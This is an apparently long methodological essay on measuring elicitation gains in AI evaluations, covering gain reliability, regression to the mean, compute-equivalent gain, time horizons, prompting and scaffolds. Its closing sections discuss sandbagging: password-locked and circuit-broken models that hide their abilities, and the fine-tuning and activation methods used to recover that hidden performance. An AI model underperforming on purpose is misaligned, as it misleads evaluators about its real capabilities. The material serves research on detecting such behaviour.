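Suppose a model attempts ten tasks with a limit of 60 minutes each. At baseline it finishes four, in 20 minutes on average. After elicitation it finishes eight, in 35 minutes on average. The model now finishes tasks it couldn't finish before, but averaging only the finished runs makes it look slower. Counting each unfinished run as 60 minutes gives averages of 44 and 40, but both are too low because those runs needed more than 60 minutes. Survival analysis estimates the share of tasks finished by each point in time. The median time was over 60 minutes at baseline and is under 60 after elicitation.

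If every run has the same limit, this estimate is the share of runs finished so far, and no special method is needed. Survival analysis becomes useful when limits differ or a server fault ends some runs early. A run that crashes after 20 minutes still shows that the task takes longer than 20 minutes. This reasoning works only if the crash had nothing to do with the model's progress, so it doesn't apply to a run where the model gave up because it was stuck. Some survival methods also assume that every run would eventually finish, so they produce a finite time even for a task the model could never complete.

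### Why gains are less reliable than scores

Even without a cap, noise affects gains more than scores. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences rather than noise. Suppose the true baseline scores of a group of AI models have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and are unrelated to their baseline scores. Each measured score also includes noise with a standard deviation of 4 points.

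reliability of baseline scores = 20² ÷ (20² + 4²) = 96%

reliability of gains = 3² ÷ (3² + 4² + 4²) = 22%

Baseline and elicited scores correlate at about 0.95 in this example, because strong models do well both times. Subtracting the baseline score from the elicited score cancels most of the real differences between models but keeps the noise from both measurements. A ranking of these models by gain would mostly reflect chance. With four times as many questions, the noise would halve and the reliability of the gains would rise to 53%.

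The psychologist Carl Bereiter described this difficulty in 1963. In 1970 Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby went further and advised researchers to reframe questions about gains. Later statisticians, including David Rogosa and John Willett in the 1980s, defended gain scores. They pointed out that when everyone improves by a similar amount, reliability is low even though the gains may be measured precisely. In the example, the average gain of 20 models would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so an evaluator could easily detect an average improvement of 8 points.

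A difference between two average gains is less precise. With ten older and ten newer models, its standard error would be about 2.9 points, so if the older models gained 3 points more on average, that could easily be due to chance.

### Using the same questions for both scores

High correlation between baseline and elicited scores makes it harder to rank models by gain, but it helps when measuring one model's gain over many questions. Hard questions tend to stay hard after elicitation, so using the same questions for the baseline and elicited runs cancels out differences in difficulty.

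Suppose an evaluator gives partial credit on 100 tasks, the standard deviation of the marks is 30 points in both runs, and marks on the same task correlate at 0.8. The standard error of the gain is then:

different tasks in each run: √(30² ÷ 100 + 30² ÷ 100) = 4.2 points

same tasks in both runs: √(2 × 30² × (1 − 0.8) ÷ 100) = 1.9 points

Using the same tasks in both runs reduces the standard error as much as using five times as many tasks would. To get this benefit, the evaluator must calculate the change on each task, then the average and standard error of those changes. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of 4.2 points even though the tasks were the same.

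For right-or-wrong questions, the paired standard error depends on how many answers changed:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here b is the number of questions newly solved, c is the number newly failed and n is the total. For the earlier rise from 80% to 92% on 200 questions, with 30 newly solved and 6 newly failed, the standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for separate samples. Pairing helps less here because many answers changed.

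If tasks come in families that share the same difficulty or software, the changes within a family aren't independent. The evaluator should then average the changes within each family and calculate the standard error from those averages, giving each family equal weight.

Pairing scores by task doesn't correct for a cap on those scores. Tasks with full marks in both runs show a change of exactly zero, which lowers the average gain and often its standard error. The evaluator should report how many such tasks there are.

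### Regression to the mean

The earlier warning about keeping only failed questions applies whenever a noisy first result decides which tasks to keep, and the false gain can be large. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks half the time. It fails about 50 in the first run, and the evaluator keeps only those, so the baseline on the new test is 0%. In a second run with no elicitation, the model solves about half of them, and its score rises by about 50 points. On the full set, it would have scored about 50% both times.

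This is regression to the mean. Results that someone selects for being low are partly real and partly bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't usually repeat. The size of the effect depends on reliability:

expected second result = average + reliability × (first result − average)

In the example, all the tasks are equally hard for the model, so the differences between them in the first run are entirely due to chance. Reliability is zero, and a rerun of the failed tasks scores 50% on average, the same as the full test. Most real tests are more reliable. Suppose a model always solves 60 tasks, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 half the time. It scores about 70% and fails about 30 tasks. Reliability is 76%, but a technique that has no effect would still appear to produce a large gain on the failed tasks, from 0% to about 17%.

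The same thing happens when an evaluator works hardest on models that scored below expectations. Some of those models were unlucky and would have scored higher on a rerun anyway. Selecting high results inflates scores instead, so METR's use of task groups on which an agent had already succeeded could have inflated that agent's score. Choosing the best of several prompts also inflates the score. If ten prompts are equally good and chance moves each score by about 4 points, the highest of the ten will be about 6 points too high on average.

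After choosing tasks, models or prompts, the evaluator should therefore rerun both the baseline and the elicited version and calculate the gain only from the new results.

The direction in which selection would bias a result also matters. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores influence the marks that AI judges give on a five-point scale. Marks tended to fall, possibly because those near 5 had little room to rise. The paper therefore separately analyzed 60 combinations of model and task whose baseline marks were not near the ceiling. Marks fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. Leaving out the highest baseline marks would, if anything, make later marks rise through regression to the mean, so the selection can't explain the fall.

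## Converting gains into training compute or task length

Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a virology test may be very different improvements, and correcting each test for noise and ceiling effects doesn't put them in the same unit. Evaluators sometimes convert gains into a quantity outside the test. The main options are the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement and the length of task that a model can complete.

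### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues proposed a conversion into compute in December 2023. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a model as much as an enhancement does. An enhancement can be any technique that developers or users add after the main training, such as a better prompt, a tool or fine-tuning. The calculation has four steps:

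1. Measure a model's score without the enhancement, and record the compute C that its developer used to train it.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach this higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 50% with a plain prompt and 60% with solved examples. If reaching 60% with the plain prompt would take five times as much training compute, the examples have a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

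The researchers ran no experiments of their own. They relied on tables in other papers, which rarely included an unenhanced model that scored exactly the same as an enhanced one. So they usually looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger unenhanced one, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. This gives a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, when its prompt included solved examples (few-shot prompting) than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 26 times as much compute, and few-shot prompting was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

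Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and some were worth more than 20 times. These results describe models from 2020 to 2023, and they vary greatly from task to task:

| Enhancement | Largest gain | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | More than 26 on SuperGLUE | About 2 on two other language tests |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | None on translation |
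| Chain of thought | More than 67 on a letter-joining puzzle | About 9 on some mathematics tests, less on others |
| Training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 on human preference ratings | None on many language tests |

Several of these figures are ratios between the model sizes that happened to exist. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so lower bounds from that family come out at about 9 or 67. An enhancement to the smallest PaLM model could not have received a bound above 67, however well it worked. The method gives no bound for the largest model in a family, because there is no larger unenhanced model to compare it with. Evaluators studying the newest models will often face this problem and have to extrapolate.

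### Weaknesses of the compute figures

An enhancement that raises a model's score on one test as much as 20 times the training compute would doesn't make the model as capable overall as one trained with that much compute. More compute improves a wide range of skills, while many enhancements improve only a few. Davidson and colleagues also warn that researchers may choose tests on which their own technique does well.

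They calculated each gain at a single model size, although the gain may grow or shrink with size. When it does, its value in compute depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose an unenhanced model scores 40% and improves by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while the enhanced version scores 50% and improves by 20 points. The unenhanced model needs ten times the compute to reach 50%, which makes the enhancement worth a factor of 10. The enhanced model needs only about a third of its compute to score 40%, which makes the enhancement worth a factor of about 3. Both calculations are reasonable, so an evaluator has to say which one a figure uses.

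A high figure can also mean that extra compute raises scores on that test only slightly. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers, and the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the largest PaLM on a set of competition mathematics problems. That comparison implies that the fine-tuning was equivalent to at least a 67-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute, which gave estimates of 1,700-fold for the fine-tuning and 1.2-million-fold for the fine-tuning plus a majority vote. They described some of these estimates as "implausibly high".

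PaLM also made enhancements look better because Google had trained the largest version on too little text for its size, so scaling up improved performance less than it could have. Davidson and colleagues repeated their chain-of-thought estimate with models whose size and amount of training text were probably better matched. On seven of eight question sets, chain of thought helped only as much as multiplying training compute by 1.2 to 2. On the eighth, the larger unenhanced model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

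The method can't measure a scaffold's gain over a bare model on tasks that the bare model can't attempt, such as operating a web browser. On those tasks, an evaluator can only compare one scaffold with another. Multiplying the gains from several enhancements could also overstate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

### How the assumed maximum changes the answer

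Converting a score into compute doesn't remove a ceiling effect. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by 1 for each tenfold increase in training compute, and an enhancement lifts a model's score from 90% to 96%. If a perfect model would score 100%, the log-odds rise by 0.98, which is worth about 10 times the compute. But if errors in the answer key limit even a perfect model to 97%, then 96% is almost at the top. The evaluator should replace the ordinary log-odds with ln[score ÷ (maximum − score)], and the same six points become much more valuable:

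| Maximum possible score | Compute-equivalent gain of a rise from 90% to 96% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 99% | 15 |
| 98% | 28 |
| 97% | 100 |
| 96.5% | 430 |

The model and the enhancement are the same in these rows. Noise also matters more near the maximum score. With a maximum of 97%, an elicited score of 95% instead of 96% would reduce the gain from 100 to about 20. That one-point difference is roughly the standard error of such a score on 500 questions.

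In practice, the evaluator would estimate the effect of compute from unenhanced models, and that estimate also depends on the maximum. Suppose one of these models scores 60% and another, trained with ten times the compute, scores 80%. The enhancement is then worth 10 times the compute if the maximum is 100% and 77 times if it is 97%, so the correction is smaller than before but still large.

The conversion also depends on the shape of the curve. If scores rise in a straight line until they reach the maximum, a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points anywhere below it, and the six-point gain is worth only a factor of 2. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared an S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, using a large collection of benchmark results, and found that they predicted scores about equally well. An evaluator therefore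 can't assume that general benchmark data will favour the S-shaped curve, which gives a factor of 10, over the straight line, which gives a factor of 2.

With enough unenhanced models, the evaluator could graph their scores against training compute and read off how much compute it takes to reach 96%, without assuming a shape for the curve. This would also make it easier to compare older and newer models when nobody knows how scores relate to ability, as long as everyone accepted the logarithm of compute as the unit of ability. Near the ceiling, however, the graph is almost flat, so a small error in the score leads to a large error in the compute estimate.

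Estimating the maximum is often the most useful step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, before fitting an ability scale:

corrected score = (score − guessing score) ÷ (maximum score − guessing score)

The researchers set any negative result to zero and took the scores for random guessing and the maximum from the benchmark's makers. If an evaluator has only a rough idea of the maximum, reporting the compute-equivalent gain for two or three plausible values is better than picking one.

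### Compute as a yardstick since 2023

Ho and colleagues made it possible to convert gains through many benchmarks at once. Their "Rosetta Stone" scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This formula applies item response theory to a benchmark's average score instead of to a single question, so the researchers could include benchmarks without published question-by-question results. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and set the scale's zero point and unit with WinoGrande, an older reasoning test. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

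The scale is still limited by its benchmarks. Its formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing raises the floor on some tests and label errors lower the ceiling on others. The researchers also think the fit probably overstated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them.

They relate capability to training compute with a second equation:

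capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of the training methods. A gain in capability is therefore worth a factor of exp(gain ÷ k) in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because each family used one training recipe at several sizes. Suppose that elicitation raises a model's capability by 0.3:

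| Source of k | k | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 12 |

The amount of training compute equivalent to a modest capability gain is uncertain by a factor of nearly 3, and the uncertainty is greater for larger gains. The researchers didn't know why LLaMA 3.1 differed from the others.

Existing scores on the scale can't measure elicitation, because Ho and colleagues kept only the best score when a model had several results on one benchmark, for instance with and without few-shot prompting. They also left out scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. To measure elicitation, an evaluator would have to enter the baseline and elicited versions as separate models and, to meet the paper's standard, test each on at least four benchmarks.

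Compute has also become a less familiar measure of how good a model is. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from no change to fiftyfold. They note that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well. Someone who compares models from different developers in step 3 could mistake a better training recipe for the effect of a prompt.

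The calculation still holds if better algorithms reduce the compute needed at every level of capability by the same factor, because the ratio of C′ to C stays the same. But if they change k, an enhancement that adds 0.3 to capability will correspond to a different amount of compute from one generation to the next. Ho and colleagues assumed that k was constant because they lacked the data to check.

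Evaluators outside the leading companies now have little chance of checking a conversion into training compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. The ratio between two models' compute is still correct if an evaluator overestimates both by the same factor, but if only one estimate is wrong, the compute-equivalent gain is off by the same factor as that estimate.

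Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Loss is a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems. Loss can't replace compute as the unit for elicitation gains, because prompts, tools and scaffolds don't change the pretrained model's loss.

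For these reasons, a compute-equivalent gain is now most useful within a family of open models that differ only in size. Calculating one for a single frontier model depends on figures that the developer usually keeps private.

### Time horizons as a unit of gain

Task length is easier to interpret, and an evaluator can measure it without knowing anything about a model's training. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate a time horizon. They time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the time a task took those experts, and find the length at which that chance is 50%, or another level such as 80%. METR fits a logistic curve, which we can write as:

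log-odds of success = β × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)

This resembles the Rasch model, except that difficulty comes from human working time. Suppose β is 0.6 and a model's time horizon is 2 hours. It succeeds on 50% of 2-hour tasks, 35% of 4-hour tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks. If elicitation adds 1.2 to the log-odds on every task, the time horizon doubles twice, to 8 hours.

The natural measure of gain is the ratio of the two horizons, here 4. Unlike a score of 90%, a time horizon can double, because tasks have no maximum length. But the ratio may depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. A technique that mostly prevents careless mistakes on short tasks could double the 80% horizon and hardly change the 50% one, so evaluators should report both.

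Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85) among models with both measurements. Each extra 0.3 of capability corresponded to a horizon about 3 times as long. The elicitation gain of 0.3 above would therefore be equivalent to roughly 6 times the training compute or 3 times the task length.

Measuring a gain in time horizon as a difference can give a very different impression from measuring it as a ratio. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of larger token budgets, the frontier's 80% time horizon rose by about 12 hours and another recent model's by just over 3 hours. But the two horizons grew by similar factors, about 7 and 6, and rounding alone could explain the gap between those factors.

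Ratios are the better default because the curve uses the logarithm of task length. But it is again a matter of convention whether going from 20 to 40 hours counts as the same improvement as going from 2 to 4. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises this objection to benchmarks in general.

Some people translate a ratio into months of progress, much as METR in 2024 compared the effect of OpenAI's training with the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a technique that quadruples the horizon is worth about 7 months of progress. At METR's older estimate of 7 months per doubling, cited in *METR Time Horizons*, the same technique would have been worth 14 months. Because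 the value in months depends on the pace of progress, anyone who uses months should also give the ratio.

### The longest tasks in the suite

Time horizons have no fixed upper limit in theory, but an evaluator can only measure them with tasks that exist. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people 8 hours or less. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks of 8 hours and nothing longer. With β at 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 13 of them and a model with a 64-hour horizon about 17, so a difference of four tasks would separate horizons that differ fourfold. A model that solved every task would have no finite horizon, just as a perfect score has no finite log-odds.

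Faulty tasks have the same effect as errors in an answer key. If a bug made 10% of attempts at the 8-hour tasks fail whatever the model did, an evaluator who estimated the horizons from those tasks would get about 12 hours instead of 16 and 33 instead of 64. The ratio would fall from 4 to 2.8. Elicitation would seem to help less than it does, because the estimate for the more capable version would shrink by a larger fraction.

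METR has responded by adding harder tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which raised the estimated pace of progress. In the November report, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These additions raise the ceiling, but they also mean that an evaluator can't compare a baseline from the old suite with an elicited result from the new one.

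The new figure also applies only to some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks requiring judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the models' designs useful. A scaffold that lets a model run tests and correct its code might lengthen its time horizon on programming tasks but not on tasks that require judgement.

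Errors in the human times affect gains less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the baseline and elicited horizons are both too long by that factor, which cancels out of their ratio.

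The error doesn't cancel if it grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but could not test this without more data. Suppose the people who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the short ones. If elicitation raised a model's horizon from 2 hours to 16 by the slower group's standard, it might appear to have risen only from 2 hours to 8. A weaker model's gain from 15 minutes to 2 hours would be correctly recorded as a factor of 8, so the stronger model would wrongly seem to have benefited half as much.

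METR measured elicitation in this unit when it compared commercial coding agents with its own scaffolds. The result for Claude Code corresponds to a ratio close to 1. The ratio for Codex was probably below 1, though METR could not rule out an improvement with Codex. Because both versions of the model attempt the same tasks, evaluators who make such comparisons should resample whole tasks, recalculate both horizons each time and report the spread of the ratios.

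## Reading published gains from few-shot prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning

Readers of a published result rarely have the data to fit an ability scale or convert a gain into compute. They usually have a few scores and a claim, such as that a scaffold nearly doubled a model's performance or that a prompting technique no longer helps. They can still check how well the scores support the claim.

### Checking a published comparison

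Five facts are worth writing down before any calculation:

1. The baseline score, and the prompt and tools that produced it.
2. The elicited score, and whether it came from the same version of the model.
3. The top of the scale, allowing for errors in the answer key, and the score that guessing would earn.
4. The number of questions and of repeated runs.
5. Whether the researchers put equal effort into each model.

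The reader can then calculate absolute, relative, normalised and log-odds gain for each model. If the same model gains more on all four, the comparison doesn't depend on the measure. If the measures disagree, anyone claiming that one model gained more needs to justify preferring one measure. The comparison can't be settled if a score is so close to a limit that the test couldn't have shown a gain as large as the other model's.

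Even when all four measures agree, the interaction may be removable. Evidence is stronger when a technique raises one model's score and lowers another's by more than chance would. For prompting, these changes of sign are the best evidence available.

### Few-shot prompting from GPT-3 to o1-preview

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported that solved examples raised its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 14.6% to 29.9%. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, they raised it from 76.2% to 86.4%. Which test benefited more depends on the measure. Natural Questions gained more in points (15.3 against 10.2), as a ratio (2.05 against 1.13) and in log-odds, but LAMBADA had the larger normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement achieved (43% against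 18%).

Part of the LAMBADA gain came from making the task clear. The examples had a blank at the end of each passage, which showed GPT-3 that the answer had to be a single word.

Brown and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on LAMBADA in 2020. The examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by about 10. Because one change is a loss and the other a gain, the largest model benefited more on this test whether the changes are measured in absolute or relative terms.

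By 2024, the effect of few-shot examples had reversed for at least one model. Five examples raised GPT-4's score on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, from 78.9% to 81.4%. According to *From Medprompt to o1*, five examples significantly lowered o1-preview's score on the same test. MedQA gives firmer evidence than the smaller medical tests because one percentage point is about 13 questions and the researchers ran each prompt three times. Across all the medical tests, examples had an inconsistent and, on average, slightly harmful effect on o1-preview.

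This matters for dangerous-capability tests that rely on few-shot prompts, such as the virology questions Anthropic has run with ten solved examples in the prompt. If examples lower a reasoning model's score, such a test will underestimate the model's capability. The evaluator should also try a prompt without examples, use a few reserved questions to pick the better prompt, and report that prompt's score on the rest.

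### Step-by-step prompts and Medprompt

Asking for step-by-step reasoning has become less useful in a similar way. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the request on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by 13.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. Among models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did 3.3% worse. The request also made the reasoning models take 20–80% longer to answer.

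The two Gemini models give the clearest comparison, since one improved and its successor declined. If the decline is real, it doesn't matter whether these percentages are points or proportions. The small positive gains of o3-mini and o4-mini are harder to interpret without their baselines. Some of the decline also reflects the higher baselines of models that reason by default. Khan's Prompting Inversion fits the same pattern, but its evidence is weaker.

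Medprompt combines several techniques. It picks solved examples that resemble the question, includes reasoning written by the model itself, and takes a majority vote over several runs with the answer choices shuffled. These are its results on MedQA:

| Model | Plain prompt | Medprompt | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Normalised gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.9% | 90.2% | 11 points | 1.14 | 54% | 2.5 |
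| GPT-4o | 84.4% | about 92% | 8 points | 1.09 | 49% | 2.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | at most 100% | at most 4 points | at most 1.04 | at most 100% | no limit |

GPT-4's two scores come from different versions of the model. The first release scored 78.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo, which came out months later, scored 90.2%. GPT-4's apparent lead over GPT-4o on every measure of gain therefore holds only if the newer version contributed little to the score. If GPT-4 Turbo would have scored 82% with a plain prompt, its normalised gain would be 46% and its odds ratio 2.0, both lower than GPT-4o's, though its gain would still be slightly larger in points and as a ratio.

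The choice of baseline also affects the reported gain. *From Medprompt to o1* says Medprompt reduces errors on tests like MedQA by nearly 50%. That figure matches a baseline of 81.4%, GPT-4's score with five ordinary examples. The reduction is 54% when measured from the plain prompt.

The comparison cannot be settled for o1-preview, which answered only about 51 questions incorrectly with the plain prompt. To match GPT-4's gain in points, it would have needed a score of 107%. It could match the normalised gain at 98.1% and the log-odds gain at 98.3%, but only if the answer key allows scores that high. Google researchers had earlier found wrong labels, missing information and ambiguities in a small but notable share of MedQA questions, and *From Medprompt to o1* suggests that o1-preview may already have reached the resulting limit.

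Scores on other tests can help locate such a limit. On the clinical knowledge part of MMLU, o1-preview scored 93.6% with a plain prompt, but GPT-4 Turbo had reached 95.8% with Medprompt, so o1-preview had room to gain at least 2 points. On a practice exam for the last step of the US medical licence, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview all scored between 80.6% and 81.3%, although they differed by several points on the exams for the earlier steps. Faulty or unanswerable questions could have capped all three models near 81%. If so, they had almost no room to improve on that exam, and a reader who assumed a maximum of 100% would overestimate the room by about 19 points.

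Other techniques still worked on o1-preview. Majority voting raised its score on every benchmark, and asking it to take its time rather than answer quickly generally helped too. Both make the model reason more, whereas solved examples mostly show it a kind of answer it can already produce.

### A scaffold that nearly doubled a score

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tests covered theory of mind, the ability to work out what people know, believe or want. A typical question asks where someone will look for an object that another person has moved. Each strong model received 195 questions with answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times. The researchers then scored the result on 3,900 questions from four benchmarks.

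OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 without a scaffold and 0.763 across 57 runs with one. The best run reached 0.912, which Qian and colleagues report as a relative gain of 87%. A perfect score would have been a gain of 105%. For Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 0.761, the largest possible gain was 31%, so no scaffold could have produced a gain of 87%.

Five builders wrote scaffolds for both models, with three runs each, so the effort was about equal. The scores below are averages over those runs:

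| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-flash | Which model gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 49% to 75% | 76% to 87% | GPT-5.4-mini on all four measures |
| MMToM-QA | 41% to 70% | 75% to 84% | GPT-5.4-mini on all four measures |
| Hi-ToM | 57% to 73% | 82% to 77% | GPT-5.4-mini on any scale |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% to 71% | 98% to 96% | GPT-5.4-mini on any scale |
| BigToM | 50% to 89% | 49% to 92% | Undecidable |

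The overall result is less certain than it appears from the table. The normalised gains are 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini-3.5-flash, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error if scores varied equally between runs for both models. The order reverses with the scaffolds written by Gemini-3.1-Pro. GPT-5.4-mini went from 48.8% to 71.3%, a normalised gain of 44%, and Gemini-3.5-flash went from 76.1% to 88.1%, a normalised gain of 50%.

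The losses on Hi-ToM and MuMA-ToM are more informative. With scaffolds, Gemini-3.5-flash got some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right, and each of the five builders made the model worse on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini improved in all 20 combinations of builder and benchmark.

BigToM has two options per question, and both models started at the score expected from random guessing, so we can't tell from their baselines whether one was much closer than the other to solving the questions. MMToM-QA also has two options, and GPT-5.4-mini's 41% is too far below 50% to be due to chance on 600 questions. The model may have answered in an unreadable format or misread questions that ask for the least likely option. All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini controlled the answer format and 45 handled reversed wording, so some of the gain probably came from fixing spurious failures.

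Many scaffolds contained ordinary code that answered questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In the runs that recorded how each question was answered, code handled about 94% of BigToM questions. One scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 used fixed rules for practically every question on all four benchmarks and scored 0.879, which measures how well Opus 4.7 can write rules for these tests. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds, its average rose to 0.706 in one programming environment and 0.656 in another. These averages are better estimates of what GPT-5.4-mini can do without a stronger model's help, though the scaffolds also relied partly on code.

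Qian and colleagues explain the smaller gains of Gemini-3.5-flash with what they call a headroom law. Across models and benchmarks, the gain correlated at 0.75 with the room left above the baseline. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the baseline. If every scaffolded model scored 85% whatever its baseline, the correlation would be 1. The results were close to this pattern with a scaffold designed by people, which brought the two models to 93.9% and 94.1%. The difference between their gains was almost entirely the difference between their starting points.

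Another way to compare the gains is to count changed answers. The best scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini newly solved 1,717 questions and newly failed 105, a ratio of 16. The best scaffold for Gemini-3.5-flash newly solved 772 and newly failed 63, a ratio of 12. These ratios estimate how much each scaffold multiplied the odds of answering a given question correctly, and they differ by only 1.7 standard errors. The odds ratios calculated from average scores, 11 and 5, look much further apart. The estimates from counts are valid only if a scaffold helps equally with every question, which was clearly untrue here, so they don't prove that the two gains were equal. But they show how much of the apparent difference depends on the calculation.

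### Models with a known hidden score

Fine-tuning studies can avoid some of these problems by using a model whose hidden ability the researchers already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. The score with the password is the top of the scale. Researchers can then calculate the share of the gap recovered as they would performance gap recovered, but with the model's own locked score as the baseline.

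For example, if a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, and fine-tuning raises the locked score to 50%, the fine-tuning has recovered 75% of the gap. The ordinary normalised gain, which assumes a maximum score of 100%, would be only 37.5%. The 75% figure is the right one for judging the technique, because the locked model had only 40 points to recover.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. On the task of explaining errors in code, training on reference explanations left scores well below the password score, but training on explanations written by the strong version of the same model raised them to that level.

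An evaluator who didn't know the top score would miss that shortfall. They would see the score rise and level off, and might conclude that the model had reached its limit. The same kind of shortfall appeared when Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model. The locked models overtook the weaker model but often stayed far below the scores they reached with the password, however many demonstrations they received. This weakens evaluations that fine-tune a new model on an older one's answers, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

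*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested more techniques on models of this kind and found that fine-tuning could reveal hidden skills but that activation steering, which adds a fixed quantity to a model's internal activity, could not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, challenged the finding on steering. They set part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount. On multiple-choice questions, their method recovered 94–101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. On the locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

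The method needs a record of the model's internal activity in its honest state, which an evaluator may not have if the model is hiding something on its own initiative. It also failed on circuit-broken models, which have extra training to scramble that activity whenever the hidden skill would appear.

The best technique can depend on how the skill was hidden. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, report these scores for models built on the base version of Mistral:

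| How the skill was hidden | Five examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning, average of five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock | 57.8% | 28.2% (± 17.1) |
| Circuit-breaking | 26.8% | 58.4% (± 2.3) |

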